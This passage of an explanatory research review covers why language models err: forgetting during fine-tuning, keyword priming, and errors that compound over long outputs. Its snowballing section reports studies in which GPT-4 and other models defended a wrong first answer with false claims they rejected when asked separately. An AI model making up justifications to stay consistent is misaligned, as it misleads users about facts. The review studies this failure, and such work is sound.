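The more new facts the model learned, the more old ones it lost. Exposure to the unknown examples was the same in the first five rows, so exposure alone does not cause forgetting. The split between attention and feed-forward layers is less reliable, because training all the attention weights still caused forgetting in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers prevented it only by training a single attention matrix. Freezing weights is therefore one way to stop a model from learning new facts, which is useful only if the developer does not want it to learn them.

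### Name-like places and random identifiers

To test interference directly, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each a real country. Some had names made by recombining pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Every question asked which country a place was in, so the two groups differed only in their names. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on between a thousand and a million such facts. The model learned all the new facts in every case and kept at least 90% accuracy on the known facts in the training set.

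Training on a million name-like places lowered accuracy on held-out real places by 39 points. With identifiers, the loss stayed between 0 and 4 points at every scale. Kaplan and colleagues also tried invented country names and random labels as answers, which made little difference. At a million facts, the loss was 38 to 41 points with name-like places and about 4 points with identifiers.

They then created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with tokens from identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's hidden states for each kind of name and those for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then trained on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

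| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The order of the similarities predicts the order of the losses. This is strong evidence against simple displacement, since a million identifiers take up at least as much room as a million names. It is also evidence against a habit that spreads evenly to all questions. But the experiment covers only one small model and one relation, and real fine-tuning data contains few random identifiers.

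### How a new fact changes an old answer

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Suppose that the network represents each subject *x* by a vector *k*ₓ, its key, and each possible answer *y* by a vector *u*ᵧ. A matrix *W* stores the facts by adding up one product for each, where *a*(*x*) is the stored answer for *x*. To answer a question about *x*, the network multiplies *W* by the key and compares the result with every answer vector:

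$$W = \sum_x u_{a(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

The score *s*ᵧ(*x*) is the logit of answer *y*. If all keys were perpendicular, the key for Milan would retrieve only "Italy". In practice keys overlap, so other stored facts contribute a little to Milan's scores.

Now the network takes one training step on a new fact with subject *n* and answer *b*. For the usual training loss, the slope with respect to each answer's score is the answer's current probability, minus 1 if it is the right answer. Moving against that slope with learning rate *η* changes the matrix by

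$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_b - \bar u)\,k_n^{\top}$$

where *ū* is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the network currently gives them. The step raises the new answer and lowers whatever the network was predicting. Its effect on an old subject *o* follows from multiplying the change by the old subject's key:

$$\Delta s_y(o) = u_y^{\top}\,\Delta W\,k_o = \underbrace{\eta\,u_y^{\top}(u_b - \bar u)}_{\text{answer term}} \times \underbrace{k_n^{\top}k_o}_{\text{overlap}}$$

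The answer term is the same for every old subject, so only the overlap between the two keys determines how much of the change applies to Milan.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Italy" leads "Greece" by 1.0 in Milan's scores. The network then learns that Bergadena is in Greece, which raises "Greece" relative to "Italy" by 2.0 in Bergadena's scores. If the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7, "Greece" gains 0.7 × 2.0 = 1.4 on "Italy" in Milan's scores. This exceeds the lead of 1.0, so the model now places Milan in Greece. If the new place is instead named by an identifier with an overlap of 0.1, "Greece" gains only 0.2 and the answer stays "Italy". With these numbers, the model gives the wrong country for Milan when the overlap exceeds 0.5.

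With many new facts, the pushes go in different directions and partly cancel. What remains behaves like random noise, whose size depends on the sum of the squared overlaps, *S*. Under a Gaussian approximation, Kaplan and colleagues obtain

$$\Pr[\text{forget } o] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right), \qquad S = \sum_j (k_{n_j}^{\top}k_o)^2$$

where *m* is the old answer's lead, *d* is the number of dimensions of the vectors and *g* is a decreasing function. Doubling every overlap has the same effect as learning four times as many facts. The formula also fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown questions, where the right answer probably has a smaller lead.

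The derivation assumes for simplicity that no two new facts share an answer and that none has the old fact's answer, although the experiments reused the same country names throughout. It also assumes that the keys stay fixed during training. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much.

The formula even predicts the wrong order of damage if the similarities in the table are used as the overlaps. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give a sum of squares of at least 200,000, while the sum for 10,000 name-like places cannot exceed 10,000. The identifiers should then do more damage, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. The raw similarities probably overstate the relevant overlap, because hidden states tend to share a large component whatever the text. The formula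 explains why similar names do more harm, but its account of scale depends on a quantity nobody has measured directly.

### Protecting old answers with self-distillation

If forgetting comes from changes to the scores of old answers, one remedy is to penalise such changes. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy. They then continued training on known and unknown facts together with the loss

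$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the training answers. The second measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the frozen copy's on the same text. A larger *λ* protects old facts better but slows the learning of new ones.

With *λ* = 1, accuracy on held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak, instead of 15, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy was about 95% after self-distillation, compared with 85–86% after ordinary fine-tuning.

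Methods that limit changes to the weights did much worse than self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues tried four, including LoRA and a penalty on the distance from an earlier version of the weights. At their best settings, these methods left held-out accuracy between 80% and 83%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Strengthening one penalty raised held-out accuracy to 87%, but then the model learned only 44% of the new facts.

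The associative-memory model suggests why. The size of the weight change for a new fact depends on that fact's key and answer, not on the old subject's key. A penalty on that size therefore discourages learning about Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee equally, although only learning about Bergadena risks damaging what the model knows about Milan. Self-distillation instead penalises changes in scores, where the damage appears. It doesn't use the held-out questions, so the protection must carry over from training questions about similar subjects.

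In a further experiment, applying the penalty only to the frozen copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to the full vocabulary, with a loss of about 3 points. Applying it to 76 random tokens left the loss at about 10 points, the same as ordinary fine-tuning in that setting. The scores that need to be preserved are therefore those of the likely competitors, such as other countries.

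Both remedies also worked on the Alpaca data. Accuracy on known facts ended 1.7 points below its peak with self-distillation, 0.9 points below with attention-only training, and 7.4 points below with ordinary fine-tuning. The factual test had only 229 questions, so the two remedies differed by about two answers. A grading model chose the self-distilled model's responses over reference answers 52.3% of the time, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning (50.5%). The rate was 47.2% after attention-only training.

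### What changes inside the network

Kaplan and colleagues also tracked the hidden states of held-out places in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the first epoch, these moved by about 5% (measured as one minus the cosine similarity) under every kind of training. They then stopped moving if the new places were identifiers or if the researchers used self-distillation. With name-like places and ordinary fine-tuning, they kept moving, to about 11%. This supports interference, but it also means that the keys change during training, although the derivation assumes they stay fixed.

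Dang and colleagues instead measured attention to the person's name just before the answer, in their models trained on facts about invented people. They averaged it over layers 12 to 24 of 28, where it was highest. As the share of unknown facts in one question type rose, attention to the name fell, and so did accuracy. Both fell faster when the training set had no known facts of that type. A short final round of training on known facts, which had restored much of the lost accuracy, also restored attention to names.

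To test whether the change in attention causes the errors, Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values. The model then forgot much less about the affected type of fact and did better on real facts from Wikidata. However, the same penalty lowered accuracy by 3.7% in a model trained only on known facts, and attention to names fell in some of the tests where accuracy improved. The change in attention to the name is therefore at most a partial cause of the errors.

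Dang and colleagues also examined similarity in wording. They trained a model on a reasoning task about unknown people, then tested it on rewritten versions of the task about known people. For example, if the original task asked whether someone's birth year is odd, one version asked whether it is even, and another asked the original question in entirely different words.

| Test question | Tokens shared with the original | Drop in accuracy |
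|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar words, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar words, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different words, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different words, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording, even when those questions asked for something else. Wording cannot explain the gap between names and identifiers, because Kaplan and colleagues used the same question for both. Errors may spread both between similar subjects and between similar questions.

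In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small network from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. The network first learned which answers are common, such as which universities people often attend. Its accuracy then stayed flat while attention circuits for recall developed. After that, it began to learn facts about individuals and, at the same point, to make confident false predictions about people it had never seen. Ordinary next-token training on true biographies was therefore enough to produce hallucinations without supervised fine-tuning.

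When Zucchet and colleagues continued training a network on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Including some of the old biographies reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial collapse. Attention patterns barely changed throughout. They then reproduced the main results in a tiny network with one feed-forward layer and no attention, trained to match 8,192 random keys to 30 answers. They concluded that the new training mostly damages the associations stored in feed-forward layers.

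The two findings about attention are compatible if the damage starts in the feed-forward layers. Attention depends on the hidden states a layer receives, so it can shift even if the attention layers' weights stay the same. In Kaplan and colleagues' freezing experiment, training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. The weaker attention to names in Dang and colleagues' models could therefore result from altered hidden states, although the penalty experiment suggests that it then adds to the errors. The models also differ greatly. Zucchet and colleagues' network had 44 million parameters and was trained only on biographies.

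The model may still store the old facts when its recall of them collapses early in training. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that recall of old facts can collapse during fine-tuning on new ones, recover as training on the same new facts continues, and then decline more slowly. The model never sees the old facts again, so they must have survived the collapse. Whether recall collapses depends on the new answers. If they overlap with the answers to only one group of old facts, recall of that group stays mostly intact while recall of the other group collapses and recovers.

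This seems to conflict with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the kind of answer hardly matters, but they spread their answers evenly over many countries, so training did little to favour any one group of answers. A dataset whose new answers all come from a narrow set could shift many old answers in the same direction. That would hide the old facts without erasing them, while interference between individual facts would cause the slower, more lasting decline.

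### New answers in unrelated questions

Learning a new fact can also change a model's answers about quite different subjects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords. The models learned the texts one at a time, alongside other material. One text described hurricanes as popular gathering places and associated joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model gave "vermilion" as the colour of polluted water, sand and human skin.

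Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it by how many times more probable the keyword becomes in unrelated sentences. They could predict its strength from the keyword's probability in the text before training. Priming usually occurred when that probability was below about one in a thousand, with very little above that level. The pattern held across PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three presentations of a text, 20 training batches apart, were enough to produce it. A high priming score does not always mean a wrong answer, because a word can become a hundred times more probable and still be unlikely.

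Priming was much weaker across themes, so a text about a colour had little effect on questions about jobs or countries. This is consistent with the idea that similarity between questions matters, but the subjects here (joy and polluted water) have little in common. A surprising answer might cause more priming because learning it requires a larger change to the model. Priming rose with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues consider the mechanism unexplained.

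Two methods reduced this priming. The first adds intermediate explanations to the text so that the keyword is less surprising. It lowered the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama. The second discards the largest 8% of the weight updates and keeps the rest. In PaLM 2, it reduced priming by 96%, and the model still learned the text. Much of the priming therefore comes from weight updates that the model does not need to store the new fact.

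### Habit and interference together

Kang and colleagues studied questions that the model could never answer and found that fine-tuning determines whether it guesses or declines, which is evidence for habit. The evidence for interference comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who found that a model starts to get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly when their subjects resemble the subjects of the new facts. Both effects can occur in the same training run. For example, a model fine-tuned on obscure towns might learn to name a country for any town, and also begin to give the wrong country for Milan.

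The remedies therefore differ. Self-distillation keeps "Italy" as the answer for Milan, but it does not teach a model to decline questions about a town it has never encountered. Labelling unfamiliar examples "I don't know" does teach this, but it adds no new facts and can make the model decline questions it could have answered, as happened in Gekhman and colleagues' relabelling experiment.

The identifier experiment does not rule out every kind of habit. Kaplan and colleagues argue that a habit should do equal harm with names and identifiers, because the model sees the same number of unknown facts in both cases. That is true of a habit that applies to all questions, but a habit can also apply only to inputs similar to the training examples. A model trained on identifiers might learn to produce arbitrary countries for strings that begin with "Loc_", which Milan does not resemble. If it were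 trained on Bergadena and thousands of similar names instead, it might learn to do so for anything that looks like a town name. Such a habit would also cause more forgetting when the training strings look more like place names, with the intermediate names falling in between.

The wrong answers could help to distinguish a general habit from interference between individual facts. Suppose a model learns that invented places with Italian-sounding names are in Greece and that those with Spanish-sounding names are in Norway. If the model has learned a general habit for towns, its errors on Milan and Madrid should show the same mixture of Greece and Norway. If the errors come from interference, the model should mostly answer "Greece" for Milan and "Norway" for Madrid. A separate habit for each type of name could also produce this second pattern, but it would hardly differ from interference. In the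 associative-memory model, both happen because an old subject's key overlaps with the keys of new subjects, so the old subject retrieves their answer.

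## Why does a model defend a wrong first answer?

A model can state a falsehood because of something it wrote a moment earlier. In 2023, researchers asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It answered "No" and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) call this snowballing, in which a model makes an early mistake and then makes further false statements that fit the mistake and that it would not otherwise make.

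### From the first word to a false factorisation

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a reply with answer *a* and explanation *e* to a question *q* is a product:

$$p(a, e \mid q) = p(a \mid q)\; p(e \mid q, a)$$

The model chooses an answer first and then writes an explanation for it. Suppose it gives "No" a probability of 55% and "Yes" 45%. Greedy decoding outputs "No", and the text doesn't show that "Yes" was almost as likely. In ordinary writing, a reason usually follows a sentence such as "No, 9677 is not a prime number", and the obvious reason is a pair of factors. But 9677 is prime, so any factors that would support this answer are false. To avoid a second false statement, the model would have to give no reason or retract its answer.

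A model gets little practice at retracting an answer during pre-training. In an extended version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) point out that people revise their drafts but publish only the result, so a model may learn to treat the text so far as correct. They also link snowballing to exposure bias. In pre-training, a model always continues text from its training data, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes.

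Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing under two conditions. First, the reply gives the answer before any reasoning, as replies to yes/no questions often do. Second, finding the answer takes more sequential steps than the network can perform in one forward pass, a single run through its layers to produce one token.

### The limit on one forward pass

Each layer of a language model can make many comparisons at once, but a step that depends on another step's result must run in a later layer. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer question adds work without adding layers.

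Theorists make this limit exact by comparing networks with circuits. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input is. The circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates (a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1). A gate can take any number of inputs, but the number of gates can grow only polynomially with input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews proofs that transformers, the networks behind almost all language models, can solve only problems in TC0 if they answer in one pass and store numbers with realistic precision.

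Showing that this rules out any of the questions that Zhang and colleagues used requires an unproved assumption. One of their tasks is a case of graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. Graph connectivity is among the hardest problems in L, the class of problems a computer can solve with very little working memory, so if any problem in L lies outside TC0, graph connectivity does. *Let Me Think!* (2025) calls it a common conjecture that some problem in L lies outside TC0, but in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open whether TC0 equals even the wider class P, which contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. Assumptions of this kind can fail. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) covers OpenAI's proof that the exponential-time hypothesis, which many other results had relied on since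 1999, is false.

The case is weaker for primality testing. Zhang and colleagues argue that if it were in TC0, it would also be in L. That would be surprising, but the conjecture about graph connectivity does not rule it out.

The limit also concerns inputs that grow without bound, but these questions were small. In each of Zhang and colleagues' 500 flight puzzles, 12 one-way flights form two separate trees, and no route has more than two flights. Checking for a route of at most two flights takes a fixed number of steps, so TC0 circuits can do it for any number of cities. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites tests in which leading models were almost perfect on small graphs. The theory therefore explains why one pass must fail on large enough problems, if the conjecture holds, but not why GPT-4 failed on these. A more likely reason is that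 its training had not taught it to solve them in one pass.

### Three sets of 500 questions

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, chosen so that a wrong answer would lead to a claim they could check:

- **Primes.** Is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? The right answer is always "Yes", and a wrong answer calls for false factors.
- **Senators.** Has a given US state ever had a senator who attended a given college? The right answer is always "No", and a wrong answer calls for a name.
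- **Flights.** Given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one city to another? The right answer is always "No", and a wrong answer calls for a flight that is not on the list.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions in April and May 2023, with greedy decoding and no examples in the prompt. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98.4% of ChatGPT's replies and 95.7% of GPT-4's. Every wrong answer came with a justification. The paper then took the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session, for example whether 9791 is divisible by 13.

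| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

The paper's own counts for ChatGPT on senators, 98 of 153, give 64.1%. Average accuracy was 39.87% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4. The extended version adds Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, which got 66.7% of the questions wrong and recognised 93.7% of its false claims.

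Tossing a coin would have given an accuracy of 50%. An inability to compute the answer in one pass could explain a score near that level, but not one of 16.6%. The models must have favored one answer, and because every question in a set has the same right answer, the scores mostly reflect which answer they favored.

Another test from 2023 supports this reading. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and only 2.4% in June. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a follow-up with 500 composite numbers, which the original test had left out. The March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so neither could tell primes from composites. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The first word of the reply about 9677 was therefore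 probably a default guess, which the model then had to justify.

### Reasoning first, and other remedies

If the error starts with answering too early, delaying the answer should help. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, which prompts a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In the extended version, they also combined three questions of the same kind into one, such as whether any of three numbers is not prime.

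| Model | Wrong answers, original prompt | Wrong answers, step by step | Wrong answers, step by step, combined questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 60.1% | 9.4% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.4% | 3.9% | 56.9% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 66.7% | 66.9% | – |

The prompt removed most of the errors that ChatGPT and GPT-4 made on single questions, but the remaining errors still snowballed. GPT-4 made 58 errors in 1,500 questions, and in 55 of those errors it supported its mistake with a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. In one flight puzzle, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when there were only two, then chose the nonexistent flight as the next leg.

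On the combined questions, both models went back to answering before reasoning. One of the printed examples wrongly treats 2171 as prime (it is 13 × 167), so some of the replies counted as wrong in that set may have been right.

Changing how the software picks tokens did little. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 lowered GPT-4's error rate by less than 2 points, which makes sense because the answer still comes first, whichever word is sampled. Zhang and colleagues also tried beam search on Llama-2. This method extends several probable partial replies at once (here ten), so a reply that starts with the right answer could end up ranked above one that starts with a wrong one. Llama-2 made fewer errors on primes and more on senators, and its average error rate did not change.

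### Did the model know better?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models made false claims for the sake of consistency, not for lack of knowledge. But the correct answer to most of the checking questions was "No", so a model that answered "No" to everything would appear to recognise every false factor and every missing flight. Asking about true factors and real flights as well would have revealed such a bias, but neither version of the paper reports this control.

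Some of the results suggest that the models were not simply answering "No" to everything. GPT-4 answered "Yes" to most of the original questions about senators and flights. It had wrongly offered John P. Hale as a graduate of the University of Pennsylvania, but when the researchers asked about him, it confirmed that he had been a senator for New Hampshire and named his actual college, Bowdoin. A bias towards "No" cannot produce that answer. GPT-4's 92.5% on primes is weaker evidence, because those questions asked only for a "Yes" or "No". ChatGPT usually failed to reject its false factors, so there is little sign that it could recognise those errors.

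Checking a claim is also easier than finding an answer. Showing that 9677 is prime by trial division takes 25 divisions, one for each prime up to its square root, while checking the claim about 13 takes one. GPT-4's correct reply about 13 therefore shows that it could reject the justification, but doesn't show that it could have answered the original question.

The best evidence that the early answer causes the later falsehoods is the improvement from step-by-step prompting. But this prompt both delays the answer and gives the network more forward passes before it answers, so either could explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues did not try changing only the first word, for example by starting GPT-4's reply with "Yes".

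A model can contradict what it says in isolation even when it has no earlier mistake to defend. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested models with questions that described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar candidates, then added a fact that ruled one out. Across 2,925 questions, eight configurations of recent GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong name in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. The paper attributes the errors to strong associations. For example, a description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity may still lead a model to Einstein. A correct reply in a separate session is therefore not enough to show that an error snowballed.

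### How often models take an answer back

A model that has written a wrong answer can still correct itself in the next sentence. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured how often models do this unprompted. They asked three chat models to name a person who met two conditions, such as a politician born in New York City, or to name a child of a celebrity's less famous parent. They let each model continue writing after its answer.

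Their check on what the model knew avoids the problem of a bias towards "No". For a wrong answer such as Hillary Clinton, they asked where she was born, which a model cannot answer with "No". They kept only wrong answers that the model's own replies contradicted. These are the shares of such answers that each model retracted:

| Model | Two conditions | Child of a given parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
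| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

Between 77% and 99% of the retracted answers were wrong. The models could recognise a mistake but seldom did.

One reason is that the model often stops before it can retract a wrong answer. On the two-condition questions, Llama 3.1 stopped immediately after the name in 74% of cases. When Yang and Jia added "is" after the name to make the model continue, it retracted 57.4% of its wrong answers. Continuing probably helped because the sentence after a politician's name tends to state where the person was born, which brings the contradiction into the text. Adding "is" made no difference on the questions about parents, and in the case of 9677, writing more produced false factors.

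Yang and Jia also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the models' hidden states to separate right from wrong answers to other trivia questions. The probe was poor at identifying which of the models' own answers were right, but good at predicting which ones the model would retract. Yang and Jia conclude that a model usually "believes" its wrong answer while writing it, even if it would contradict that answer in a separate session. If so, it is misleading to say the model "knew better", because its weights contain the contradicting fact but its hidden state does not reflect that fact as it writes the answer.

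To test whether this internal signal causes retraction, they shifted the hidden state at the last token of the answer. A shift towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, and a shift towards "right" made them retract almost none. This is good evidence that the signal controls retraction, but the intervention does not make a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. With the added "is", Llama 3.1 retracted nearly all of its wrong answers to the two-condition questions, but it also retracted most of its right answers, so only about half of its retractions were justified.

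Fine-tuning gave a better result. Yang and Jia trained Llama 3.1 on its own answers, each followed by a statement of whether it was correct. On new questions of the same two kinds, the model retracted 84.5% and 90.3% of its wrong answers, and 78% and 90% of its retractions were justified. The probe also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues had suggested similar training, on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an admission of error and then a correct solution.

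### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models, called reasoning models, learn in training to write out their reasoning before the final answer, so they do this routinely without the step-by-step prompt. Each token they write gives the network another forward pass, which can lift the one-pass limit if the reasoning is long enough. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer stays within TC0 if the number of reasoning tokens grows only logarithmically with the length of the question. If the number can grow polynomially, a transformer with a simplified form of attention can solve exactly the problems in P.

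Yang and Jia left reasoning models out of their study because these models often take back statements, writing things like "Wait, no, that's not right." They noted that the models also explore alternatives they do not need. The low retraction rates in the table therefore apply to small models that answer directly.

A wrong conclusion can still appear early in the reasoning and shape what follows, as ChatGPT's imaginary third flight did. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) describes several studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on factual questions. In one of these studies, the reasoning models tended to amplify errors in their reasoning instead of correcting them. Snowballing would look like this, but a higher hallucination rate does not show when a model settled on its answer. The rate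 could also be higher because the model lacks the facts or guesses more readily.

The same survey covers work by Xie and colleagues, who found that the order of answer and reasoning can affect whether a model hallucinates. They proposed a prompting method that combines an answer-first reply with a reasoning-first one. If a stated answer had no influence on the reasoning after it, the order should matter less. But the order also determines how many forward passes come before the answer, so the comparison has the same weakness as the step-by-step experiment.

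## Do errors multiply as an output or conversation grows longer?

After giving a wrong answer, a model can go on to write a false justification for it in the next sentence. A long report or conversation gives the model many more chances to make mistakes, and each mistake stays in the text it builds on. In lecture slides, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2025) argues that models that write one token at a time "cannot be made factual" for this reason. If each token has the same small chance of leaving the set of correct answers, the chance that the whole answer is correct falls exponentially with its length.

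### The compounding formula

Let *p* be the probability that a model gets one step right, where a step can be a token, a sentence or a calculation. The probability of *t* steps without any error is

$$P(\text{no error in } t \text{ steps}) = p^{\,t}$$

Setting this equal to a success rate *s* and solving for *t* gives the length at which the model still succeeds with that probability:

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

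A run has a 50% chance of having no errors after about 69 steps at *p* = 0.99, and after about 693 steps at *p* = 0.999. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it allows a run about ten times as long with the same chance of having no errors.

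LeCun's slides mention one assumption, that errors are independent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three:

- The error rate is the same at every step.
- An error at one step does not affect the chance of an error at another.
- The model never recovers from an error.

The error rate differs between tokens. In "Milan is a city in Italy", a model could easily get "Italy" wrong but is unlikely to get "a" wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and proposes a separate error rate for these key tokens. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the model never gets the others wrong. The text then has a 40% chance of containing no errors. If all 1,000 tokens had a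 1% error rate, the chance would be 0.004%.

This is still exponential decay if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it grows more slowly or even stops growing, but they have not fitted their model to data. Their suggestion is plausible for an essay that develops one argument, but less so for a biography or a list of references, where almost every sentence adds another fact.

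Miranda proposes testing the formula against a model of errors that allows recovery. Suppose that at each step the text leaves the correct path with probability *e* and returns to it with probability *r*. The probability of being on the correct path after *t* steps is then

$$q_t = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^t$$

Without recovery (*r* = 0), this formula reduces to LeCun's. With *e* = 0.01 and an assumed *r* = 0.09, the probability of being correct at a given point levels off at 90% as the text grows longer. Recovery matters most when only the final result counts, as in a calculation. It helps the reader of a biography less, because a false birthplace in the second paragraph is still false even if the tenth paragraph is accurate.

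Older evidence suggests that errors are not independent. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the extra errors that exposure bias causes. The excess grew almost linearly with length, and greedy decoding produced over 70% more errors.

### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that requires no stored facts and no planning. The prompt lists 100 common words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model adds its value to a running sum and replies with the new total. If the total is 57 and the user names "doubt", which is worth −64, the right reply is −7. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake does not make every later turn count as wrong.

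The study tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which were told to reply without any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% to produce that result, which does not fit near-perfect accuracy at the start. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. The models remained almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a value or only had to add two numbers, so the difficulty lay in combining these operations while keeping track of the total.

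The decline could come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduces it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this second effect, in which a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely.

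Larger models lost less accuracy as the conversation grew longer. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen3) were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct. But their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors, so size did not remove self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. A model trained to predict the most likely continuation may predict another wrong total after a history full of them.

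The experiment is good causal evidence because the researchers planted the errors themselves. If they had only compared runs that happened to go well or badly, the bad runs might have contained harder sums. The task is artificial, however, and a wrong total is a simpler kind of error than an invented biography. The experiment still shows that an error rate can rise even when the prompt contains all the information the model needs, which no account of fact recall would predict.

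### Thinking and other remedies

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models run in thinking mode, in which they reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete tasks instead of continuing a pattern. The second is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. The models' reasoning also did not refer back to earlier answers.

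Prompting an ordinary model to think step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma 3 models still made more errors after a history with errors. This test is harder to interpret because the researchers had to generate faulty reasoning to match the wrong answers they put in the history. Otherwise, those answers would have contradicted the reasoning before them.

Asking models to check their previous total before each new step helped Gemma 3 at first, but its accuracy collapsed after the checks used up the available context. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Removing older turns from the context worked better. This is possible for a running sum because each step needs only the latest total, but a long report may need information from its first page.

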